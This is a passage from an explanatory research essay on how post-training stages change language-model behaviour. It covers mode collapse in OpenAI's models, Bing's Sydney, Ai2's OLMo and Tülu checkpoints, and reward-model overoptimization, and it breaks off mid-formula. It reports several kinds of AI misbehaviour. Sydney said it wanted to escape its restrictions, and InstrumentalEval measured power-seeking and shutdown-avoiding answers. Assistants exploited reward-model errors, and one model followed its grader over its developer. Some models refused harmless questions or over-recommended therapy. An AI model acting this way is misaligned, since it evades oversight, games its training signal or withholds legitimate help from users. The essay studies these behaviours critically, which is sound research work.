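That explanation is incomplete, because raising the temperature T did not bring the variety back. At 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they soon became incoherent. To see how this can happen, suppose the model gives 99% probability to a stock phrase, 0.99% to one sensible alternative, and the remaining 0.01% to 50,000 nonsense tokens, split equally.

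| | T = 1 | T = 1.4 | T = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 99% | 93.6% | 41.4% |
| Sensible alternative | 0.99% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| All nonsense tokens | 0.01% | 2.9% | 54.9% |

Nonsense makes up most of the output long before the sensible alternative becomes common. Changing the prompt sometimes worked better. When janus presented the request as a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002's numbers were more evenly distributed than davinci's.

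### OpenAI's model index

Soon after publishing, janus heard from several credible sources that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF, and posted a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI confirmed this in its "Model index for researchers", which listed each model's training method. OpenAI later took the index down, but *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the two most important entries, and *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) covers more of the series.

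| Model | Built on | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | (GPT-3 base model) | None |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | (GPT-3.5 base model) | None |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 series | PPO against a reward model |

FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", is a form of supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI trained FeedME models on demonstrations written by people and on model-written responses that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The method uses no reward model or reinforcement learning, although human preferences still affect which examples are included in the training set.

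The selected responses follow the distribution

q(y|x) ∝ m(y|x) · a(x, y)

Here m(y|x) is the probability that the models supplying the samples write response y to prompt x, and a(x, y) is the probability that a labeller gives it full marks. If two answers are equally common but one gets full marks 60% of the time and the other 6%, the first appears ten times as often in the training set. The formula has the same form as the optimum for RLHF, with m as the reference model and a in place of exp(r/β), so it isn't surprising that FeedME could narrow a model's answers too. But FeedME imitates a fixed set of responses, while PPO keeps drawing new ones from the model it is training.

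RLHF may also have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. When a reader asked where the rated samples came from, Jan Leike of OpenAI answered, "A mix of previously trained models", and said that probably very few came from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models, but if some had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned similar behavior from their samples.

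The index revealed another problem with the original comparison, which was that the two models differed in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. Janus had compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, but OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a newer base model whose training data included billions of lines of computer code. Outsiders could hardly have known this, since OpenAI had not yet used the name GPT-3.5 in public.

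Several later sources repeat the index's claims. For example, Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* calls text-davinci-003 a "true" RLHF model and refers readers to the index for details. Agreement among these sources adds little evidence because they all rely on the index. The index is sufficient evidence here, since OpenAI was describing its own models by name.

### What survived the correction

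The observations about text-davinci-002 still describe that model accurately, although the explanation for them does not hold. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from janus's employer, the AI company Conjecture, compared the base model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. On janus's first random-number prompt, text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, did not collapse onto 97. Across four such prompts, the base model was not consistently more varied than the tuned ones.

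Another of janus's examples was a story about a chatbot's lawyer in which the narrator kept walking out. In the follow-up, davinci, which had no fine-tuning, ended the story that way in six of ten attempts, but the test used a temperature of 0.3, which itself reduces variety. Like janus, the researchers first used davinci as their base model, but they switched to code-davinci-002 after readers corrected them.

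They suggested that the KL penalty might make RLHF models' outputs more varied than those of models with ordinary fine-tuning, which usually has no such penalty. If the penalty's coefficient, β, is small, the outputs could still become much less varied.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen was not persuaded. In Branwen's experience, text-davinci-003 was much narrower than the other model and kept writing the same kind of sentimental verse even when asked for other kinds. Branwen objected that the follow-up had calculated entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, only for the next token. A model can have many likely words at every step and still produce the same story each time.

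Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, gave the example of a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard towards positive sentiment, which turned almost any prompt into a description of a wedding party. OpenAI's early work on summarisation produced a model that wrote its summaries to one template, with recurring misspellings. Both models did have reinforcement learning against a reward model, so RLHF can cause mode collapse, at least when developers overdo it. OpenAI's data on GPT-4's calibration also suggest that RLHF can make a model overconfident.

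Branwen's later reference page, *mode collapse*, accordingly attributes the effect to post-training "like RLHF or instruction-tuning". That broader claim fits the evidence much better than the original one. OpenAI warned in the index that models trained by the same method might have had different data, so the gap between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could be partly due to data. This makes it harder to tell from these models how much each method contributes.

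### Whether OpenAI misled its readers

The argument started again on the forum LessWrong in February 2025, when someone accused OpenAI of lying about its research for most of 2022. Nearly everyone had taken OpenAI's January 2022 announcement to mean that customers were using RLHF models.

The defence rests on a footnote to the same announcement, in which OpenAI disclosed that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method" and promised to describe it in a later publication. One reply argued that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, although it had done little to clear up the confusion and had left that to individual researchers.

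The charge of misleading readers is well supported. The footnote contradicts the natural reading of the main text, and "slightly different" is an odd way to describe leaving out reinforcement learning, which the announcement had called the core of the method. Nobody in the dispute produced evidence of intent, which a charge of lying would require. A careful reader in early 2022 could have known that the API models differed from the ones in the paper, but could not have known what the differences were.

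### Bing's "Sydney"

Microsoft opened a preview of a new Bing chatbot in February 2023. Fortune (2023) recounts that in one long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape its restrictions and declared its love for him. ChatGPT rarely did anything like this, and people wondered why two chatbots built on OpenAI's technology behaved so differently.

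Within days, Branwen suggested that the model was probably an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had fine-tuned on sample dialogues. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on 19 February that, in Branwen's account, Microsoft had licensed an advanced model before OpenAI applied the RLHF it used for ChatGPT, then rushed the model out to beat Google.

One argument was that ChatGPT was less than three months old, and setting up RLHF from scratch in that time would have been very hard, whereas supervised fine-tuning is easy. OpenAI also had good reason to keep its expensive feedback data to itself. The other evidence was Sydney's behaviour. It repeated itself as base models do, and tended to get steadily worse once a conversation went wrong, while ChatGPT usually returned to its normal manner.

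After an anonymous tip and some confusing remarks by a Microsoft manager, Branwen doubted the GPT-4 half for a while and considered whether the model was a more heavily trained GPT-3. But the GPT-4 half was right. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running "an early version of this powerful model", GeekWire reported.

Microsoft did not mention RLHF in that statement. The nearest thing to confirmation is a later Wall Street Journal report. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* says that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about putting GPT-4 into Bing without further training. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* gives much the same account, but both articles rely on the Journal, so they count as one source. "Further training" could mean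 a first round of RLHF, or it could equally mean continuing training that Microsoft had already started.

A later New Yorker article, however, written largely from Microsoft's point of view, described hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4, and called this RLHF. Branwen suspects that the article mixed up events from before and after the launch. Mikhail Parakhin, who led the Bing chatbot, wrote on 1 March 2023 that its new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". So Bing had some RLHF by then, but Parakhin did not say when it began.

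| Claim about Bing's chatbot at launch | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| It ran an early version of GPT-4 | Microsoft's statement, in GeekWire | Official |
| OpenAI had warned that the model needed more training | Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Engadget and TheWrap | Reporting |
| Microsoft received a snapshot from partway through pretraining | Branwen's reading of the words "early version" | Inference |
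| It had little or no RLHF | Its behaviour and the short schedule | Inference, disputed |

Being right about GPT-4 makes Branwen's other guesses somewhat more credible, but it doesn't confirm them. Microsoft could have had the finished base model and tuned it badly. Yet people soon repeated the whole hypothesis as fact. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* treats it as settled that Bing Chat did not use the RLHF version of GPT-4. That is probably true of OpenAI's own RLHF version, but Microsoft may have done some RLHF itself.

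The name Sydney adds to the confusion because it refers to several models. Microsoft told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Users there got hostile replies months before Roose did. An alarming transcript from "Sydney" therefore can't be assumed to come from GPT-4 unless its date and model are known.

Even official statements about which model a company used have changed. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that a Microsoft spokesperson denied using GPT-4 in the Indian tests, and that the company confirmed its use after a separate New Yorker investigation. A brief denial to a journalist deserves less trust than a technical document that names models and methods.

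### Impressions of GPT-4's base model

OpenAI gave only a few researchers access to GPT-4's base model. One of them, Janus, shared impressions of it in 2023, but no sample outputs, because OpenAI had not yet given permission. The model seemed to Janus unusually good at working out who had written a prompt and why, and very sensitive to anything odd or incoherent in it. Janus thought this might help explain Bing's "madness".

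Branwen took up the suggestion, reasoning that a model that has learned a lot about text can draw confident conclusions from small clues, which could look like stubbornness in a chatbot. On this view, Sydney's habit of arguing with users came from the base model rather than anything Microsoft did to it.

Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, remembered the early GPT-4 somewhat differently. He said that when it first came out of training it "had a tendency to be a bit of a mirror". If a user was considering self-harm, for instance, it could encourage them. That sounds unlike a model that quarrels with its users. A base model could behave in both ways, because it continues whatever kind of conversation it is given, so seeing either behaviour is only weak evidence that a model is a base model.

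These accounts are useful because so few people used the model, but they are informal. The people giving them knew which model they were using and often had a theory about it. None of these people compared the base model with Bing's version on the same prompts. Bing's chatbot also had a search engine and Microsoft's own fine-tuning, either of which could have produced some of its behaviour.

### Checking a model's stage

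The first step is to find documentation for the exact model identifier. "GPT-3.5" and "InstructGPT" are too broad, since each name covers models trained in different ways. It is worth reading the footnotes and saving a copy of the page, as what happened to OpenAI's index shows. If the documentation describes a model from a research paper, the next step is to confirm that the company deployed that same model.

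Testing what a training stage did also requires the model from just before that stage. The confusion between davinci and code-davinci-002 showed that a base model with a similar name or size isn't enough. The developer can also withdraw one of the models needed for the comparison. OpenAI announced the withdrawal of code-davinci-002 in March 2023, about four months after releasing text-davinci-003. If both models have open weights, anyone can keep copies and repeat the comparison later.

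Dates help rule out possible origins for a model. A model cannot have been trained with a method or dataset that did not yet exist, and a transcript from before a model's release may come from a predecessor. For hosted models, the date of each test matters too, because a developer can replace the weights or the system prompt without changing the name. Once journalists had written about Sydney, Bing's chatbot could also find their articles through search and imitate the behavior they described, so tests from before the publicity are better evidence about its training.

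A model's style is a poor guide to its training stage. The web has filled up with chatbot conversations since ChatGPT's launch, so a base model trained on recent web text may introduce itself as an AI assistant, apologise, or refuse a request without any safety fine-tuning. Developers can also add more chat data during midtraining and still call the result "base". A model that has only had SFT can sound exactly like an RLHF model if its training examples came from one.

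This kind of evidence can be weak. Suppose that 90% of RLHF models hedge in a certain way, that 60% of models with only SFT do too, and that the two kinds of training seemed equally likely beforehand. Seeing the hedging then raises the probability of RLHF only from 50% to 60%. Twenty more examples from the same model hardly help, because they confirm that it hedges but not why.

### Which developers publish base models

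In 2025, many developers of open-weight models released both base and chat versions of their models. Meta did this for Llama 4, Google for Gemma 3, DeepSeek for V3.1, Moonshot AI for Kimi K2 and Zhipu for GLM-4.5. Alibaba did so for most sizes of Qwen3, but did not release the base version of the largest, which has 235 billion parameters. In 2026 it again released base versions of only some Qwen3.5 models.

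In 2025, OpenAI released only the post-trained version of gpt-oss, so outsiders can modify the weights but cannot measure what post-training changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published neither the base nor the chat weights of their main hosted models, so anyone studying GPT, Claude or Gemini has to rely on what the developer discloses about earlier versions.

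## Comparing the checkpoints that developers have released

A few developers publish the model from the end of every training stage, so anyone can run the same test on each checkpoint and see when a behaviour appeared or faded. In the models researchers have compared this way, SFT often makes the largest change, and later stages strengthen or weaken particular behaviours. These comparisons are more useful for finding when a behaviour changed than why, because the training data and the training method both change at each stage, and most comparisons follow a single training run.

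### What anyone can download

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, has released the most complete sets, including the training data. It made the Tülu 3 models by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports three checkpoints at each size. Ai2 pretrained the OLMo models itself. It released OLMo 2 with thousands of intermediate checkpoints (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*) and Olmo 3 with three kinds of chat model (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Think models reason at length before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

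| Family | Billions of parameters | Post-training stages | Reinforcement learning checkpoints in the studies below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8, 70, 405 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | End of the run |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13, 32 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | End of the run |
| OLMo 3 Think and Instruct | 7, 32 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 13 between steps 50 and 1,375, and the end of the run (7B Think) |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | 7 | RLVR only | Five, spanning 2,400 steps (coding version) |

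In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested the 13 checkpoints from within the 7B Think run. The checkpoints' step numbers are all multiples of 25, and the early ones are 25 apart, so Ai2 saved the model at least every 25 steps early in the run.

Few other developers release this much. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers ten model series whose post-training stages are all public. Nine come from Ai2, and the tenth is Zephyr, an older model. Most of what outsiders know about individual stages is therefore based on Ai2's recipes.

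### What these models can show about RLHF

None of the OLMo 3 stages uses a reward model fitted to human preferences, so none is RLHF. For the Think models' DPO data, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model usually writes the better response. For OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, a language model judged which response was better. In OLMo 3's reinforcement learning, programs check answers to mathematics and coding problems and whether responses follow precise instructions. Qwen3 32B scores responses to general chat prompts, which make up about a fifth of all prompts.

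DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF, so these models are some evidence about preference training in general. But DPO doesn't score new responses generated during training, and an AI judge may reward different things than a person would. The chat portion of OLMo 3's reinforcement learning comes closest to RLHF because a learned judge does score new responses, but Ettinger's team left out the KL penalty that RLHF normally includes.

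### Which stage changes the most

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests how well OLMo-2-7B recalls information from its prompt. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text, and ends by asking for one person's task. The base model failed on 194 of 400 prompts, the SFT model on 58, the DPO model on 49 and the final model on 48.

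SFT accounts for 136 of the 146 failures that disappeared. The drop from 58 to 49 could easily be chance, since its standard error is nearly 10 if we treat the two tests as independent. The prompts are plain text for the model to continue, so their format should not disadvantage the base model. However, this was a test of recall in one model and has no direct bearing on safety.

Kou and colleagues found a different pattern for style. They measured how far a model adapts its replies to the way the user writes, on a scale where 0 means no adaptation and 1 means that replies to different users differ as much as the users' requests do. For British spelling, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after RLVR, so DPO lowered the score slightly more than SFT did. DPO also reduced adaptation to British spelling in nine of the ten model series and to informal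 English in all ten, which is stronger evidence about the effect of a training stage than any result from a single model.

The same study shows that similar outputs can hide differences in what training rewards. After DPO, the models answered almost everyone in standard English. Kou and colleagues compared how much DPO had raised or lowered the probability of two versions of the same reply, one matching the user's variety of English and one in standard English. After adjusting for length and for how likely each reply was before DPO, they found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten series. They chose this analysis after registering their plans, and their planned test gave a clear result in only two of the series.

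### Quirks that outlast SFT

Murray and colleagues looked for unintended behaviors that models learn from SFT data. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. Most of the dataset's answers also use a Python library called sympy, which Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions, the final model used sympy 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it generated the library's output itself, often incorrectly.

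Some of these habits affect refusals. A few SFT examples decline to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and Tülu 3 learned to refuse harmless questions about that phone. Another dataset, CoCoNot, trains the model to push back on false premises, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. The model then wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining the model. Such denials became rarer when they removed the misleading examples or added questions with true premises. OLMo 3's SFT data also includes about 10,000 CoCoNot prompts, so those models are worth testing for the same fault.

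The team compared the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of the 8B model to see how later training affects such habits. They measured how much more often a habit appeared when the prompt contained its trigger. Their three examples were very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, code without an introduction after the words "Write a Python function", and a particular layout for mathematics problems with an elaborate backstory. The habits grew stronger at some stages and weaker at others, but generally did not disappear. They found no simple rule that predicted the changes.

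Three examples from one model are too few to estimate how often DPO or RLVR strengthens a quirk, but they show that a developer cannot count on later training to remove what SFT taught by mistake. The larger 70B and 405B models learned the habits too, though less consistently than the 8B model.

### Refusals and harmful answers by stage

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares base models with instruction-tuned versions from several families. The base models almost never refused, while the instruction-tuned versions refused reliably. Instruction-tuned releases have often had preference training as well, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

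Ettinger and colleagues report an average safety score, where higher is safer, for each later stage of OLMo 3 Think. Ai2 first released the 32B model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as OLMo 3.1.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning, first release | Reinforcement learning, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | – |
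| 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The 32B model gained almost nothing from DPO, and most of its improvement came after step 750. This is surprising because about 4% of the SFT prompts and 6% of the DPO prompts come from safety datasets, whereas the reinforcement learning data has no safety category. Some of the chat prompts in the reinforcement learning data come from Tülu 3's SFT data, which includes safety examples, so a few safety prompts may have been included. The AI judge may also have preferred safer replies. A single average does not show which kind of behaviour improved.

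The smaller differences, such as a gain of half a point, may be noise. When Ettinger's team repeated their evaluations on other benchmarks, the standard deviation ranged from about 0.2 to 1.5 points.

DPO can also leave refusals unchanged. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use it to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the training metrics were almost perfect, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. It is therefore hard to tell how DPO has affected a model's refusals unless someone has tested the model before and after.

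### A worked example: power-seeking answers in OLMo 3

Alparslan and colleagues studied instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. They gave 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think the same 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of such behaviour, and they counted a score of at least 0.5 as positive.

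The share of positive answers rose from 25.0% after SFT to 38.2% after DPO and 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning. It then fell to 22.4% at step 800 and 11.8% at the end. With only 76 tasks, each one accounts for 1.3 percentage points.

Because every checkpoint answered the same tasks, the most informative comparison looks at the tasks whose result changed.

| Checkpoint compared with SFT | Positive at both | Positive only at SFT | Positive only at the later checkpoint | Exact p-value |
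|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11 | 8 | 18 | 0.076 |
| Step 200 | 13 | 6 | 22 | 0.0037 |
| Final | 6 | 13 | 3 | 0.021 |

The counts match the reported rates. In the DPO row, 19 of the 76 tasks (11 + 8, or 25.0%) were positive after SFT, and 29 (11 + 18, or 38.2%) were positive after DPO.

If the extra training made no difference, a task that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Suppose n tasks changed, m of them in the less common direction. The exact paired test (McNemar's test) gives

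p = 2 · Σ_{i=0}^{m} C(n, i) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of n. For DPO, n is 26 and m is 8, so p is about 0.076. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 13, so the rise after DPO is suggestive at best.

### Allowing for many comparisons

Step 200 looks much more convincing, but it was the highest of the 15 checkpoints that the researchers compared with SFT, and more comparisons make it more likely that at least one looks striking by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 15, which gives 0.0033, and step 200 narrowly misses that threshold. The correction is stricter than necessary here because neighbouring checkpoints behave alike, but the early rise is still less certain than its p-value suggests.

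The final checkpoint is the natural one to compare with SFT regardless of the results in between, so the p-value of 0.021 for that comparison needs less correction for multiple comparisons. Alparslan and colleagues report somewhat smaller p-values from tests on the 0-to-1 scores, partly because they tested only for a decrease. The 32B Think model changed in the same direction, with 17 tasks positive only after SFT and seven only at the final checkpoint. The exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

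The best-supported change is the fall in the number of positive tasks from 35 at step 200 to nine at the end. Even in the least favourable case, where no task was positive at both checkpoints, p would be about 0.0001. Multiplying that by 120, the number of pairs among the 16 checkpoints, gives only 0.013.

### What the judges were measuring

A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out measurement error. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers. The two judges agreed on 75.0% of answers after SFT, 55.3% at step 200 and 88.2% at the end. The researchers suggest that the final model's answers were easier to classify.

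The figures suggest a less reassuring explanation, which is that Gemini scored almost every answer close to zero. After SFT and at the final checkpoint, the judges' rate of agreement exactly equals the share of answers that GPT-4o marked negative, and at the other checkpoints it is within a few points of that share. The average gap between the judges' scores is also nearly identical to GPT-4o's average score at every checkpoint. If so, Gemini's scores showed neither the rise nor the fall, and the whole pattern depends on GPT-4o's judgement. Having people score a sample of the answers would help settle this.

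The length limit is another problem, because the researchers cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, whereas Ettinger's team report that the Think models' responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. In many cases, GPT-4o was therefore probably given only the start of the model's reasoning, without its final answer. Responses also slowly grew longer over most of the run, so a later checkpoint could score lower than an earlier one just because it took more than 1,024 tokens to reach the same plan. In their own evaluations, Ettinger's team allowed up to 32,768 tokens and removed the reasoning before scoring the answer.

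Alparslan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have narrowed the model's behaviour because it rewards only correct solutions to specific tasks and keeps the model close to a reference model. Neither condition fully holds for OLMo 3, whose training used an AI judge to score general chat and had no KL penalty to limit drift from a reference model.

Changes in the benchmark results also don't match changes in Ai2's own safety score. Between SFT and DPO, the 7B model's safety average rose by 1.9 points, while its rate of power-seeking answers rose by 13. A developer who checked only one of these measures would see a very different effect from DPO than one who checked only the other.

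### Single runs and the wording of prompts

A paired test accounts for chance in the choice of 76 tasks, but it cannot show whether a second training run would give a similar result. Kou and colleagues ran the same DPO recipe four times on OLMo-2-1B, with extra training pairs that rewarded replies in the user's dialect. The extra pairs increased adaptation by 0.090 in one run and by 0.023, 0.027 and 0.030 in the others. The direction was the same in all four runs, but anyone who had seen only the 0.090 run would have overestimated the effect about threefold.

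*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) found that reinforcement learning runs also led to different language habits when they started from the same model with the same data.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the run, but that can be expensive. Extending the 32B OLMo 3 run took 21 days on 224 processors, which would cost about $226,000 at the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger's team assume. They repeated the 7B Think run on newer software and got similar performance. Running InstrumentalEval on checkpoints from both 7B runs would be a good test of whether the rise and fall recurs.

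Wording can also have a large effect on a model's answers. Murray and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the same simple question in many forms, 20 times each. It answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" If a training stage changes how a model responds to one phrasing, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts can make that look like a change in its broader behaviour.

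Some InstrumentalEval prompts come close to requesting the behaviour that the benchmark is supposed to detect. One asks the model to help organise a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and suggests considering subtle approaches and steps that people may not immediately notice. A positive answer may show only that the model followed that suggestion. Alparslan and colleagues found that about 15% of the variation in scores was explained by whether prompts used harmful wording, mentioned a social good or treated people as obstacles. They also tried to remove the effect of harmful wording mathematically, but the average score stayed exactly the same at all 16 checkpoints, which suggests that the method could not have changed the averages. Testing several rewordings of each task would be more informative.

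Tools for measuring a model can also become outdated as training continues. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on a base model and applied it to later checkpoints from reinforcement learning on code. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. When they trained a new probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 79.2%, so about half of the original drop came from using an old probe on a changed model.

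### When the data and the objective change together

In OLMo 3 Think, the SFT and DPO stages differ in their data as well as their training objective. The SFT set contains about 2.3 million examples, many of them generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The DPO set contains 200,000 pairs generated by two Qwen3 models, with a different mix of subjects. A change in behaviour between the two checkpoints could therefore come from the new objective, the new prompts, the models that generated the responses or the order of the stages.

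Changing only the training data can shift safety scores. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that four small models, including OLMo 2 1B, were more resistant to attack after training on a dataset called SafeTulu than after training on ordinary data, and were similarly capable. Even removing examples at random raised the success rate of machine-optimised prompts against a Qwen model from 47.7% to 52.0%, though that difference is within about two standard errors.

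The released checkpoints are also the product of selection. Ettinger and colleagues trained the SFT model at several learning rates, chose among the results using benchmarks and informal conversations, and merged two of them. They also tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO. The published sequence therefore consists of the best result from each stage, and a different choice at any stage could have produced a different pattern across the checkpoints.

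To isolate the effect of the training objective, a developer has to hold the data as constant as possible. Ettinger's team did this for capability, starting from a 7B SFT model with an average score of 70.3. When they trained it further on only the preferred responses from the DPO data, its score fell to 64.5. When they used DPO to train the same SFT model to prefer those responses over the rejected ones, its score rose to 72.9. The preferred responses were the same in both cases, so the gain came from contrasting them with the rejected ones.

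They also varied which stages they included. The average was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RLVR added and 74.1 with both. RLVR added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 after it. These figures come from single evaluations, and the difference between 1.8 and 1.4 is too small to interpret. The same design applied to refusals would show whether reinforcement learning improves safety by itself or only after DPO.

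Another approach keeps post-training fixed and varies the pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gives identical SFT and DPO to small models that differ only in the last stretch of their pretraining data, then tracks how their refusals erode during DPO. Any difference between these models must come from pretraining, even if it appears only during DPO. Someone with only one of the models could easily blame DPO for a weakness that began in pretraining.

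Comparing checkpoints within one reinforcement learning run also avoids much of the problem, because the objective and the pool of data stay the same. Two examples are the rise in the 32B model's safety score from 68.8 to 83.6 and the fall in power-seeking answers after step 200. Longer training can also make a model worse. Over 2,400 steps of the RL-Zero coding run, the share of prompts on which the model recalled the right task from a list of ten fell from 59% to 51%. With 300 prompts per checkpoint, that drop is about two standard errors. The run rewarded only code, so a decline in an unrelated skill would be plausible, but showing that rewarding only code caused it would take a second run of the same length with different rewards.

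## Reading what developers report about their unreleased checkpoints

Developers keep most checkpoints of their best-known models private, so outsiders must rely on papers and on system cards, the safety reports published with new models. These documents contain some of the best evidence on how behaviour changes during RLHF and later reinforcement learning. In the most thoroughly reported case, an OpenAI model increasingly followed its automated grader over its developer during training. But developers decide which checkpoints to describe and which results to publish, and versions that look like successive points in one training run often come from separate runs.

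### Reward and distance in Anthropic's early RLHF

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic tracked each model's KL divergence from its starting point during training. For much of a run, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of that divergence.

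A short argument explains why. Suppose training has shifted the model's predictions by a small amount ε. The reward changes in proportion to ε. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when training starts, so it grows in proportion to ε². Together these give

reward gain ≈ c · √KL

where c is a constant for the run. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence.

Bai and colleagues tentatively suggested that, as long as this relation holds, RLHF may only be selecting among behaviours the model already had. A developer could publish the curve without releasing any weights, but a small divergence can hide an important change. If a harmful behaviour goes from 0.01% of responses to 1% and nothing else changes, the divergence is only about 0.04.

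The curve also depends on the reward model's scores, which may be wrong. To check them, the team split its human comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one for RLHF. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the assistant was exploiting that model's errors. The team also had crowdworkers compare snapshots from different points in training. The snapshots' ratings improved substantially, but not in the way the reward model predicted.

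Bai and colleagues report that some of their earlier models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, since refusing is easier to learn than giving a good answer. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. Reporting only the harmlessness scores would have made these checkpoints look like steady progress.

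Anthropic also repeated the process about once a week. The team collected human comparisons of the newest models' answers, trained a new reward model on the old and new data, and used it to train a separate assistant rather than continuing to train the last one. The team showed crowdworkers several snapshots at once, partly to keep the data varied, since RLHF narrows a model's outputs. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant whose data included these later rounds.

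*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers a formula for why fresh reward models help. Let d be √KL and k the number of rounds, each covering an equal share of the distance. The score from a "gold" reward model, which stands in for human judgement, is then

R(d) = d · ( α − β log d + β log k )

Here α and β are constants fitted to experiments, and this β is not the KL coefficient. Setting the derivative to zero shows that quality peaks at d = k · e^(α/β − 1). With four rounds instead of one, training can go four times as far in d, or 16 times as far in KL, before quality starts to fall. The formula holds only if α and β stay the same from round to round, and it must fail for large k. Still, it is a good reason not to compare checkpoints from different runs by KL or step count alone, because the same distance could be past the peak in one run and well short of it in another.

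### Llama 2's five versions

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second family of open-weight models, describes five RLHF versions, V1 to V5. Up to V4, Meta used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model is fine-tuned on the chosen answers. After that, Meta added PPO on top of rejection sampling.

Meta trained V3 only on samples from V2, and V3 was worse at writing rhymes, so a skill can evidently fade while the average reward keeps rising. Meta then began including the best samples from all earlier versions in the training data and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

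Each version also started again from the base model, so a difference between V3 and V4 reflects new data and new reward models, not further training of the same weights. A line plotted through the five versions therefore doesn't show the effect of more RLHF.

The paper describes in unusual detail how Meta chose among candidate models. The team first compared scores from its latest reward models, then checked them against a more general reward model trained on public data, and had people rate the major versions. It ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations and used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. According to Meta's own reward models, the assistant beat ChatGPT in both helpfulness and harmlessness after V3. Its lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

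Meta even published how it combined its two reward models:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as safety-related or the safety score is below 0.15
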